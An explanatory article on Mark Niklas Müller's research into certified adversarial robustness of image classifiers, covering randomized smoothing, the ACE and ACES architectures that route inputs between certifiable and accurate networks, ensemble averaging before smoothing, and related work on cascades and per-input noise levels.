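# Mark Niklas Müller's work on randomized smoothing and compositional certified architectures

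## What a robustness certificate promises and what it costs

Mark Niklas Müller is a computer scientist who worked on provable guarantees for machine learning in Martin Vechev's Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems (SRI) Lab at ETH Zurich, first as a doctoral student (January 2021 to April 2024) and then as a postdoctoral researcher. He co-organized the 2022 Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which compares tools for proving properties of networks. His SRI Lab page now lists him as chief technology officer of LogicStar AI, which builds software agents that fix bugs. LogicStar's *Agentic AI from INSAIT and ETH Zurich* (2024) lists him among the company's founders.

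A classifier with a proof of robustness is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs than one without. Müller and his co-authors tried to reduce this loss of accuracy in four papers. *Certify or Predict* (2021), with Mislav Balunović and Vechev, introduced ACE, which sends each input either to a certifiable network or to a more accurate one. Miklós Horváth is the first author of the other three, written with Müller, Marc Fischer and Vechev. All three concern randomized smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of the input. *Robust and Accurate* (2022) applied the idea of ACE to smoothing, under the name ACES. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) proposed averaging several networks before smoothing them. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022), to which Horváth and Müller contributed equally, replaced the sampling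 with exact computation for ensembles of one-split decision trees.

### Adversarial examples and the measures of robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. With images, the change can be too small for a person to notice. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe the history of defences as a cat-and-mouse game in which researchers propose a training method that resists the known attacks, and then somebody finds a stronger attack. A certificate for an input is a proof, absolute or at a stated confidence, that the prediction stays the same for every input within a given distance of it, including inputs that no attack has yet found.

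What the certificate guarantees depends on how distance is measured. The l∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel value. The l2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker shifts 100 of them by 0.1 each, the l∞ distance is 0.1 and the l2 distance is 1. Cohen and colleagues note that this l2 distance is enough to change one pixel by 255, or 1,000 pixels by 8, on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

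The certified radius of an input is the distance up to which its certificate holds. Natural accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the classifier gets right, and certified accuracy at radius r is the share that it gets right with a certified radius of at least r. The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. Counting them as zero matters because a certificate guarantees only that a prediction is stable, so a wrong prediction can also be certified. Suppose a classifier gets two of three images right, with radii of 1.2 and 0.3, and misclassifies the third. Its natural accuracy is two thirds, its certified accuracy at 0.5 is one third, and its ACR is 0.5. Chenhao Sun, Yuhao Mao, Müller and Vechev argued in 2025 that ACR is a poor metric.

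### Bounding every output, or sampling

Deterministic certification proves robustness by bounding every output a network can produce on a region of inputs. If each pixel of an image can vary by up to some ε, the region is an l∞ ball, and every neuron in the first layer has a range of possible values. The verifier computes bounds on these ranges, uses them to bound the next layer, and continues until it has bounds on the score of each class. If the lower bound for the predicted class exceeds the upper bound for every other class, it is certain, at least in exact arithmetic, that no input in the region changes the prediction.

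Bounds of this kind come out too wide. Suppose two neurons both carry the value of the same pixel, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Their difference is always zero, but a verifier that keeps only the two ranges must allow for anything from −0.2 to 0.2. This excess width builds up from layer to layer, and in a large network it can exceed the gap between the classes. Exact methods avoid this problem and determine whether an adversarial example exists, but in 2019 Cohen and colleagues knew of none that worked beyond about 100,000 activations, and networks of that size were verifiable only after training that made them less expressive. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, still describe deterministic methods as exact but hard to scale.

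Randomized smoothing starts from any classifier, called the base classifier. It builds a smoothed classifier that adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the class the base classifier picks most often. The standard deviation of the noise, σ, is called the noise level. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, and it holds with a chosen confidence 1 − α because it is computed from a sample of the noise. In return, the method requires no knowledge of the network's internals. When Cohen and colleagues wrote their paper, smoothing was the only certified defence that had worked on ImageNet, a benchmark of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes.

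### From votes to a radius

Suppose the base classifier returns class A on a noisy copy of image x with probability p_A, the success probability. Now shift the image by a perturbation δ. The noisy copies of the shifted image come from the same Gaussian cloud, moved over by δ, and since the old and new clouds overlap, class A cannot lose all its votes at once. How many can it lose? Cohen and colleagues searched among all conceivable base classifiers with success probability p_A at x and found the worst one: it cuts the input space in two along a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For this classifier the probability of class A at the shifted image is

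Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the l2 length of the shift, Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Class A keeps its majority as long as this exceeds one half. That gives the certified radius:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.90, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. At a shift of 0.5, class A is still guaranteed at least 61% of the votes, and at 0.64 its share may fall to half. Raising p_A to 0.99 increases the radius to 1.16, so the last few percentage points of agreement add a lot to the radius.

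The formula is tight in the sense that, for any longer shift, some base classifier with the same p_A has a smoothed version that changes its prediction. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires knowing more about the base classifier. Real networks are rarely the worst case, so a certified radius is best read as a lower bound on robustness. Cohen and colleagues construct a smoothed classifier that no perturbation can fool, yet the formula gives it a radius close to zero. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) report a persistent gap between certified robustness and the robustness found in experiments, and narrow it by adding assumptions about how fast the base classifier's output can change.

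For a neural network p_A has no known closed form, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure, CERTIFY, has four steps:

1. Draw a small batch of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the class that the base classifier returns most often as the candidate.
2. Draw a fresh and much larger batch, usually 100,000, and count how often the base classifier returns the candidate.
3. Turn the count into a lower bound on p_A with a Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for the success rate behind a series of yes-or-no trials. The chance that the bound lies above the true p_A is at most α, usually 0.001.
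4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the candidate and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second batch has to be fresh because the class that wins a vote was probably slightly overrepresented in it by chance, and reusing the same draws would inflate the radius. At moderate radii, using a confidence bound instead of the observed frequency reduces the radius only slightly. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies receive the same label, the bound is about 0.989, and at σ = 0.5 the radius shrinks from 1.163 to about 1.145.

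The sample size limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all n copies agree, the bound cannot rise above α^(1/n), which is 0.99993 for 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, so no certified radius can exceed about 3.8σ, however robust the classifier really is. Using ten times as many copies would raise this limit only to about 4.3σ, and sampling is already slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify one small image from the CIFAR-10 benchmark and 110 seconds for one from ImageNet on a 2018-era graphics card.

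The full theorem gives the radius as R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_B is the probability of the runner-up class. CERTIFY also simplifies this formula by setting p_B to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A. As Delattre and colleagues point out, the full formula can certify an input even when p_A is below one half, if the remaining votes are spread over many classes. But it requires confidence bounds for several classes at once, each at a stricter error level.

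### The price of noise

Doubling σ would double the radius if p_A stayed fixed, but heavier noise lowers p_A by wiping out the details that tell one class from another. Cohen and colleagues measured the combined effect on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, using a separate 110-layer network for each noise level. The last column gives the ceiling of 3.8σ.

| Noise level σ | Natural accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 | Largest possible radius |
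|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% | 1.91 |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% | 3.81 |

No row is best on every measure. The network at σ = 1.00 certifies the most images at radius 1.5 but misclassifies more than half of the unmodified images. The one at σ = 0.12 has the best natural accuracy but certifies nothing at radius 0.5, which is above the ceiling on its certified radius. On ImageNet, natural accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.00.

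These figures are averages. Sun and colleagues used one pretrained smoothing model to find the σ that gives each CIFAR-10 test image its largest certified radius. The best σ varied widely between images, so any single value adds too much noise to some images and too little to others.

With σ fixed, a larger certified radius requires a higher p_A. An ordinary network does poorly on images with heavy Gaussian noise because they are unlike its training data. Cohen and colleagues therefore added noise of the same strength during training, and later researchers designed training objectives that reward consistent predictions under noise. To raise p_A, Horváth and colleagues used ensembles.

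Denoised smoothing puts a denoiser in front of a classifier, so that the classifier receives something close to a clean image instead of a noisy copy. The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so the denoiser and classifier together can count as one, and the same certificate applies. Diffusion models, the image generators that learn to turn noise into pictures step by step, work very well as denoisers here, and a single denoising step is enough. They are now standard for building base classifiers from off-the-shelf parts, and Sun and colleagues credit them with the best certified accuracy at small radii.

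### Where the guarantee stops

Because certification relies on sampling, certifying 10,000 images at α = 0.001 may produce up to ten false certificates on average. The theorem describes the smoothed classifier, but the program that runs in practice predicts from a limited number of noisy copies and abstains when the vote is close. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can push the vote towards a tie and force the program to abstain without contradicting the certificate.

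A less obvious problem is that the theorem assumes real numbers, while computers round. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, showed that rounding can make certificates false. When a computer adds noise to a pixel value a, the possible rounded results depend on a. Voráček and Hein used this to build a one-pixel base classifier that subtracts a = 210/255 from its input, adds it back, and returns class 1 if it recovers exactly the original input. This happens practically every time for noisy copies of 210/255 and only 46% of the time for noisy copies of 0. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, but the smoothed classifier assigns the input 0, only 0.82 away, to the other class. The proof relies on overlapping noise clouds, and after rounding, the clouds around two nearby images with thousands of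 pixel values may hardly overlap.

The same trick works on images. Voráček and Hein recast CIFAR-10 as a two-class problem and constructed a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 test images. Every one of those images has an adversarial example within distance 1. They suggest that a dishonest company could run a normal network on most inputs and switch to such a construction near a leaked test set, much as carmakers cheated on diesel emissions tests by detecting when a car was being tested in a laboratory.

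Rounding errors are probably not a major worry for certificates of networks that were not built to exploit them. Voráček and Hein also give a sound version of the procedure, which adds negligible overhead for images, and its certificates hardly differ from the usual ones for the classifiers they tested. They add that failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists, which is a good reason to use the sound version anyway. Deterministic verifiers have also produced false certificates because of rounding, but their developers can, and often do, widen the bounds to absorb the error.

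A certificate also covers only a narrow threat, and no such repair exists for this limitation. An l2 ball of radius 1 contains faint changes spread over many pixels and strong changes to very few. A small rotation of a photograph, or a passing shadow, can move it much further than that while leaving its content obvious. Horváth and colleagues acknowledge in the ethics statement of their ensemble paper that their results "do not yet extend to realistic perturbations". They also warn that malicious actors may try to convince regulators that methods like theirs guarantee general safety against real-world threats, which would lead to insufficient safeguards.

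## Choosing between a certifiable network and an accurate one

A network trained for certified robustness can be certified on some images but misclassifies many others. Those others add nothing to certified accuracy, so a more accurate network could classify them instead without losing any certificates. The difficulty is choosing which images to hand over, and doing so in a way that an attacker cannot manipulate.

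### ACE

Müller, Balunović and Vechev (2021), in *Certify or Predict*, combined two networks with a switch. The core network is large and accurate but has no certificates. The certification network is smaller and less accurate, and its training keeps its outputs easy to bound. A selection mechanism looks at the input x and returns 1 or 0, and the whole architecture, ACE, computes

F(x) = Select(x) · Certify(x) + (1 − Select(x)) · Core(x).

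Only one of the two networks determines the label of any given input. The core network can be any existing classifier and needs no retraining.

Müller and colleagues tried two selection mechanisms. One is a separate binary classifier, the selection network, trained to predict whether an image is easy to certify. The other uses the entropy of the certification network's output, which is low when the network gives most of the probability to one class. If the entropy is below a chosen threshold, the certification network classifies the image; otherwise, the core network does.

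The recommended order in eth-sri's *ACE* code repository is to train the core and certification networks first. The selection network then starts from the trained certification network's weights and is trained further, optionally on the last layer only. The entropy version has no selection network, but it requires retraining the certification network with an entropy term added to its loss.

To certify ACE at x, the verifier must prove that the selection mechanism returns 1 for every image within the permitted distance of x, and that the certification network assigns all of these images the same class. Without the proof about selection, an attacker might find a nearby image that the mechanism sends to the core network, whose behavior there has not been bounded. In the entropy version, the verifier must show that the entropy stays below the threshold throughout the region.

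Inputs that go to the core network get no guarantee. According to the repository, users should turn off the option of trying to certify the core network, because core networks are large and were not trained for verification.

On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value (l∞ distance), ACE reached 90.1% natural accuracy and 27.5% certified accuracy. Müller and colleagues described this in 2021 as the first high natural accuracy with non-trivial certified robustness. Certified training has improved a lot since then. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, retrained the main methods under equal conditions and tuned each of them carefully:

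| Method | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 91.3% | not reported |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 88.7% | about 0% |
| Interval bounds (IBP) | 67.5% | 56.0% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 63.6% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 64.4% |
| ACE, 2021 result | 90.1% | 27.5% |

IBP trains a network on the interval bounds that a simple verifier computes. SABR, a later method by Müller and others, computes these bounds only for a small box around an adversarial example. MTL-IBP mixes the loss on adversarial examples with the loss on interval bounds. The adversarially trained network resists known attacks on 72% of the images, but the verifier certified none of the first ten within 1,000 seconds each.

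MTL-IBP certifies more than twice as many images as ACE did, but its natural accuracy is eleven points lower. A random selector provides a baseline for ACE's result. If it sent 9% of the images to the MTL-IBP network and the rest to the standard network, natural accuracy would match ACE's 90.1%, but only about 6% of the images would have certificates. ACE certified 27.5% with an older certification network, so its selector must have been finding images that network could certify.

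The gap that ACE addressed remains in 2026. De Palma (2026) calls the standard accuracy of the best earlier certifiable networks "still far from ideal". *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* improved both standard and certified accuracy by training certifiable networks to imitate the internal features of adversarially trained ones. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) raised the best certified accuracy for ordinary ReLU networks by an average of only 0.37 points on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, with the largest gain at 2/255 on CIFAR-10. De Palma's method has the higher standard accuracy of the two.

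### ACES

Deterministic verification limits ACE to small certification networks. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) removed this limit in *Robust and Accurate* by smoothing both the certification network and the selection mechanism. The core network is not smoothed and processes each image once, without noise. The smoothed components process 100,000 noisy copies of each image, so the core network can be much larger than they are while adding little computation.

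To certify an image, ACES applies the procedure of Cohen and colleagues twice:

1. It lets the selection mechanism vote on noisy copies of the image and computes a lower bound p_S on the probability of the winning choice.
2. It lets the certification network vote in the same way and computes a lower bound p_A on the probability of the winning class.
3. If the vote selects the certification network and both bounds exceed one half, it returns the winning class with radius σ · Φ⁻¹(min(p_S, p_A)), the smaller of the two certified radii.
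4. If the vote selects the core network with enough confidence, it returns the core network's class with radius zero.
5. If the selection is too close to call, it returns the class on which the core and certification networks agree, again with radius zero. If they disagree, it abstains.

With σ = 0.5, a selection bound of 0.95 gives a radius of 0.82 and a classification bound of 0.99 gives 1.16. The certificate extends only to 0.82, because a larger perturbation could send the image to the core network.

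Each bound holds with confidence 1 − α/2, so the chance that at least one fails is at most α. Splitting α this way reduces the radius only slightly. In an example Sun and colleagues give for a similar two-part certificate, with σ = 1 and a success rate of 99%, the radius falls from 2.2900 to 2.2877.

Horváth and colleagues found entropy more effective than a separate selection network in ACES, although the selection network had worked much better in ACE. The change of proof method probably explains the difference. A deterministic verifier has to bound the entropy over a whole region, and because entropy depends on all the class scores, loose bounds on the scores give a very loose bound on the entropy. Sampling avoids this because the program computes the entropy of each noisy copy and counts how often it is below the threshold θ. Low entropy also suits smoothing, since a network that is confident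 on most noisy copies will often return the same class for them. The user can also change θ without rerunning the networks, which allowed Horváth and colleagues to evaluate more than 100 thresholds.

They scaled entropy to run from 0 to 1, so an even split between two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes has an entropy of 0.10, and an even split among eight has an entropy of 0.30. The table gives their ImageNet results at σ = 0.5, with a ResNet-50 as the certification network and the larger EfficientNet-B7 as the core network. The last column is the fourth column divided by the third.

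| Threshold θ | Natural accuracy | Certifiably selected at radius 1.0 | Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 | Share of selected images certified correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 83.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 31.8% | 28.2% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 75.4% | 47.8% | 35.8% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 62.8% | 39.2% | 62% |
| 0.6 | 57.2% | 97.4% | 42.0% | 43% |
| 1.0 | 57.2% | 100.0% | 42.2% | 42% |

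At threshold 0 the core network classifies every image, and at threshold 1 the certification network does. The step from 0 to 0.1 offers the best trade-off in the table, lowering natural accuracy by 3.4 points and recovering two thirds of the certificates that the certification network can produce at radius 1.0. Selecting images at random, with the same loss of natural accuracy, would recover about an eighth of them. Later steps lose more natural accuracy for each certificate gained because the selector has already picked out the easy images. Going from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers natural accuracy by 6.6 points and adds only 3.4 points of certified accuracy.

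All these percentages come from 500 test images, so 28.2% means 141 images and has a margin of error of about four points.

For CIFAR-10, Horváth and colleagues used a core network with 99.0% natural accuracy. With a certification network at σ = 0.25 and a threshold of 0.1, ACES had 98.0% natural accuracy and certified 28.8% of the images at l2 radius 0.25. ACES can also be roughly compared with ACE. Changing each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 pixel values by 2/255 moves the image an l2 distance of 0.43, so a certificate at l2 radius 0.5 also covers the attacks ACE was certified against. At threshold 0.4, ACES had 90.4% natural accuracy and certified 35.8% of the images at radius 0.5, compared with 90.1% and 27.5% for ACE. However, ACES had a stronger core network, and its certificates hold with 99.9% confidence instead of absolutely.

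In *Robust and Accurate*, Horváth and colleagues highlight that ACES has 15.8 points more natural accuracy on ImageNet than a single smoothed network with σ = 0.5 at the same average certified radius (ACR). ACES achieves this with a certification network at σ = 1.0. At a threshold of 0.4, it has an ACR of 0.800, the same as the single network, and 72.8% natural accuracy instead of 57.2%. But it certifies only 28.2% of the images at radius 1.0, compared with 42.2% for the single network. It matches the single network's ACR because it certifies some images at radii of 2 and more, which the single network cannot reach. Someone who cares about attacks of size 1.0 would lose a third of the certificates by switching to ACES.

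### Which images the guarantees cover

A compositional architecture gets much of its accuracy from images it does not certify. At threshold 0.1, ACES classifies 80.0% of the ImageNet test images correctly and certifies 28.2% at radius 1.0. The other 51.8% of test images that it classifies correctly have no guarantee at that radius, and most of them have none at any radius above 0. Certified accuracy drops from 80.0% at radius 0 to 33.6% at radius 0.25 because the core network's correct answers count as certified only at radius 0.

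Certification gives a radius for each prediction, so the user can tell which predictions have a guarantee. If an image has a certified radius of 1.0 and an attacker has altered it by less than that, the original would have received the same label. This is useful wherever the user can treat images without a guarantee differently, for example by having a person check them. If the system has to act on every prediction, the gain is much smaller, because an attacker who is free to choose the image will choose one that goes to the core network, where ACES is as easy to fool as any ordinary classifier.

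The selector also favours images that are already easy for the certification network. This keeps the loss of accuracy low, but it leaves ambiguous images unprotected, and a small change is most likely to alter the decision on those images.

### Why cascades fail and certified selection does not

An older way to combine certifiable networks, the cascade proposed in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), shows what can go wrong when the choice of network is not certified. The method trains one robust network, removes the training images that this network can certify, trains the next network on the rest, and so on. At test time, the cascade returns the label of the first network that can certify its own prediction.

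Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that the resulting certificates can be false even if every network in the cascade has a sound verifier. Suppose that for image x the first network predicts "dog" but cannot certify it, and the second network certifies "cat". The cascade returns "cat" with a certificate. If the first network can certify "dog" at a nearby image x′, the cascade returns "dog" there, although x′ is within the distance that the certificate for x was supposed to cover. Each network's own guarantee still holds, but the second network determined the label at x and the first determined it at x′.

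Mangal and colleagues wrote an attack that looks for such images and ran it on the 2018 cascades. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, one cascade appeared to certify 96.3% of the test images at l∞ distance 0.1. The attack fooled it on 89% of those, and the cascade still classified 11.2% of the test set correctly under attack. The best single network in the cascade had sound certificates for 95.5%. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a smaller share of the certificates, 10% to 12%, was false.

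ACE and ACES avoid this fault because their certificates include a proof, missing from the cascade, that every image in the region goes to the certification network. When ACES cannot determine which network is selected, it returns a radius of zero, which also avoids a false certificate. However, the selector alone can make an image lose its certificate or part of its radius.

Mangal and colleagues propose a sound alternative without a selector, in which all the networks vote. The ensemble certifies a label only if the certified votes for it outnumber the certified votes for any other label plus all the uncertified votes, which an attacker might change. In their thought experiment, three networks that are each robust on half of the images form an ensemble that is robust on 75%. On real datasets they found such gains hard to achieve, because the networks have to be robust on different images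 but overlap enough to form majorities.

### Choosing the noise level for each input

The same idea can be applied to randomized smoothing by choosing the noise level σ separately for each image, since the best value varies between images. But if a slightly altered image gets a different σ, a different smoothed classifier labels it, and the certificate fails for the same reason as in a cascade.

Sun and colleagues review several earlier approaches to this problem in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*. Wang and colleagues (2021) and Alfarra and colleagues (2022) store regions of constant σ as test images arrive, so predictions depend on earlier inputs and images can't be processed in parallel. Súkeník and colleagues (2022) need no such memory, but their proof allows σ to vary only slightly. Multiscale, by Jeong and Shin (2024), tries several noise levels and keeps the largest one that yields a certificate,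 which is often larger than the best level.

Sun and colleagues add a second smoothed classifier, the variance estimator, whose classes are noise levels σ such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Their theorem requires σ to be constant only near the input. If the estimator returns the same σ everywhere within distance R_σ of an image, and the classifier smoothed with that σ has certified radius R_c, then the whole system's prediction stays the same within min(R_σ, R_c). The proof uses the fact that, for a fixed σ, σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) can fall by at most 1 per unit of distance, so the usual argument applies within the region where σ is constant. A later version of the paper formalizes the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. In practice, each radius comes from sampling at confidence 1 − α/2, as in ACES.

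To train the estimator, Sun and colleagues measured the certified radius of each training image at every candidate σ, using only 100 noisy copies. They then turned these radii into soft labels, which penalize a wrong choice only slightly when the radii are similar. An image with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 gets almost equal labels for the three noise levels, while one with radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 gets labels that clearly favor the middle level.

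The table compares certified accuracies in percent. The two fixed-noise rows use an off-the-shelf classifier, whereas Dual Randomized Smoothing and Multiscale benefit from finetuning.

| Dataset | Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Multiscale | 76.5 | 39.2 | 21.3 | 11.4 | 5.3 |
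| CIFAR-10 | Dual | 70.5 | 45.3 | 24.7 | 12.5 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet | Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| ImageNet | Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| ImageNet | Dual | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Sun and colleagues report relative gains over Multiscale of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 on CIFAR-10, and of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 on ImageNet. In percentage points, the gains range from about 3 to 7. The dual method has lower certified accuracy than a fixed σ of 0.5 up to radius 1.25 on CIFAR-10 and up to 1.5 on ImageNet. Its advantage is that it still certifies some images at radii where σ = 0.5 certifies none, and loses much less accuracy at small radii than σ = 1.0 does. This advantage shrinks without finetuning. On CIFAR-10 at radius 1.5, the dual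 method then certifies 7.6% of the images, fewer than either fixed noise level does.

Certifying an image takes 22.6 seconds instead of 14.1, the 60% overhead that Sun and colleagues report. Training takes more computation. For ImageNet, finding the best noise level for the training images took 42 hours on 128 graphics cards.

Because the theorem allows a different classifier for each noise level, the estimator can also route inputs among specialized networks. Sun and colleagues call the routing in ACE "restricted" by comparison. ACE chooses between only two networks, relies on a deterministic verifier to certify a selector trained by heuristic methods, and targets a given radius instead of the whole range. The objection to the verifier does not apply to ACES, which Sun and colleagues do not cite and which had smoothed its selector in 2022.

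Every network in the dual system classifies noisy images, so every input could receive a certificate, but no input is classified from the clean image. On CIFAR-10, the finetuned dual system classifies 70.5% of images correctly at radius zero, while ACES can maintain 98.0% accuracy by giving up certificates on most images.

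## Averaging several networks before smoothing

In their ensemble paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2022, Horváth and colleagues tried to improve the base classifier itself, whereas a selector only decides which network classifies an image. They trained k networks with the same architecture and training method, changing only the random seed. For each noisy copy of an image, every network produces a raw score for each class, called a logit. The ensemble averages these scores and returns the class with the highest average. Smoothing treats the whole ensemble as one base classifier, so the usual certificate applies.

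Liu and colleagues had already combined ensembles with smoothing in 2020, but they averaged the networks after smoothing them. According to Horváth and colleagues, Liu's group also did not account for sampling error, so their method cannot certify an individual image at a stated confidence.

### How averaging raises the success probability

A network's prediction depends on its margins, the differences between the score of the majority class and the scores of the other classes. Noise makes a margin vary from one noisy copy to the next, and the network returns another class whenever one of its margins falls below zero. Suppose each network's margin over a rival class has variance s², and the margins of any two networks have correlation ζ. Averaging k networks leaves the mean margin unchanged and gives it the variance

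(1/k²) · (k · s² + k(k − 1) · ζ · s²) = s² · (1 + ζ(k − 1))/k.

The term k · s² is the sum of the individual networks' variances, and the other term is the sum of the covariances between them. Dividing by s² gives the variance ratio (1 + ζ(k − 1))/k. Averaging ten independent networks (ζ = 0) would cut the variance to a tenth, while averaging networks that all respond to noise in the same way (ζ = 1) would not reduce it. For any ζ in between, the ratio approaches ζ as the ensemble grows.

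For example, with two classes, ζ = 0.5, and a normally distributed margin whose mean equals its standard deviation, a single network has a success probability p_A of Φ(1) = 0.84 and, at σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.50. Averaging ten networks gives a variance ratio of 0.55, so the standard deviation falls to 0.74 of its single-network value. This raises p_A to 0.91 and the radius to 0.67. The radius would be 0.61 with three networks and could not exceed 0.71 however many networks were averaged.

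Averaging also pushes class probabilities closer to 0 or 1. If the mean margin in this example were negative, averaging ten networks would lower the probability of the correct class from 0.16 to 0.09. The smoothed classifier would already be wrong on such an image, but averaging would increase the certified radius of the wrong prediction. Averaging can also replace a correct prediction with a wrong one, when one network classifies an image correctly but the average of all ten does not.

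Horváth and colleagues model the differences between training runs and the effect of noise separately, with a correlation for each. They checked the model on 50 small networks and 100 images, with 1,000 noisy copies of each image. It fitted very well at σ = 0.25 and less well at σ = 1.0, where noise begins to change the average of the scores as well as their spread. Without assuming normal distributions, they prove only a loose lower bound on p_A. For ten networks in the example above, the bound is 0.45, which is too low to certify anything, so the argument for averaging depends on the model and on measurements.

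Drawing more noisy copies moves the lower confidence bound closer to p_A but leaves p_A itself unchanged. In an example from the paper that starts with one network and 1,000 copies, increasing the number of networks to 50 raises the expected radius by 191%. Using the same computation to draw 50 times as many copies raises it by 28%. The advantage of averaging is greatest for images near a decision boundary. When p_A is already close to 1, the number of copies matters more.

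### Certifying in stages

Certifying 500 CIFAR-10 images with ten large networks took 41 hours on one graphics card, or about five minutes per image. Horváth and colleagues proposed two ways to reduce this time.

The first, adaptive sampling, applies when the user wants to know only whether an image is robust at one target radius r. The radius formula turns this into a question about p_A, which must be at least Φ(r/σ). After choosing a candidate class as usual, the procedure works in stages, typically with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 noisy copies:

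1. Draw a fresh batch of the size set for the stage and count how often the base classifier returns the candidate class.
2. If the lower confidence bound on p_A is high enough for radius r, certify the image and stop.
3. If even the upper confidence bound is too low, abstain and stop.
4. Otherwise go on to the next stage, and abstain if none is left.

With r = σ, for instance, p_A must be at least 0.84. At the error levels used in the paper, 96 or more of the first 100 votes are enough to certify an image, and with 70 or fewer the procedure abstains. Only images with a count in between need another 1,000 copies.

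Any of the four stages could issue a false certificate, so the procedure uses a Bonferroni correction, allowing each stage an error probability of α/4, just as ACES allows α/2 for each of its two bounds. The last stage uses 120,000 copies instead of the usual 100,000 to make up for the looser bounds at the largest radii.

At radius 0.25 and σ = 0.25, 85% of the images needed only the first 100 copies and fewer than 1% reached the last stage. The average number of copies fell 55-fold, to about 1,800. At radius 0.75 it fell less than sixfold, because the required p_A is 0.9987 and even 1,000 unanimous votes are too few to establish that.

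The user has to fix the target radius in advance and learns only whether the image reaches it. The average certified radius (ACR) requires a separate radius for each image, so computing it still takes the full number of copies.

The other shortcut, K-consensus aggregation, reduces the number of networks that process each noisy copy. Horváth and colleagues rank the networks by their accuracy on noisy held-out images and run the best K first. If these K predict the same class, the ensemble returns it without running the rest. The guarantee still holds because the shortcut is part of the base classifier. With K = 5, an ensemble of ten kept its full ACR and ran 1.6 times as fast. With K = 2, it ran more than three times as fast and kept 81% of the gain in ACR over a single network.

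Together the two shortcuts made certification up to 67 times as fast, so an ensemble of ten could take less time than a single network takes under the standard procedure. But adaptive sampling speeds up single networks too. When both use it, an ensemble still takes about five times as long as one network at radius 0.25, where the 67-fold gain occurred.

Later work replaced the fixed stages with tests that can stop after any copy. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, objects that splitting α evenly wastes much of it when the batches are small, and that the staged procedure always abstains on the hardest cases. He instead uses a confidence sequence, an interval for p_A that he updates as copies arrive and that has at most probability α of ever excluding the true value.

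One version works like a betting game. For each possible value of p_A, an imaginary gambler bets on the next vote at odds that would be fair if that value were true. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, so the procedure can rule out a value once its gambler has done so. On CIFAR-10, this version took an average of 531 copies at radius 0.5, compared with 1,976 for the staged method. At radius 2, it took 2,130, compared with 4,623.

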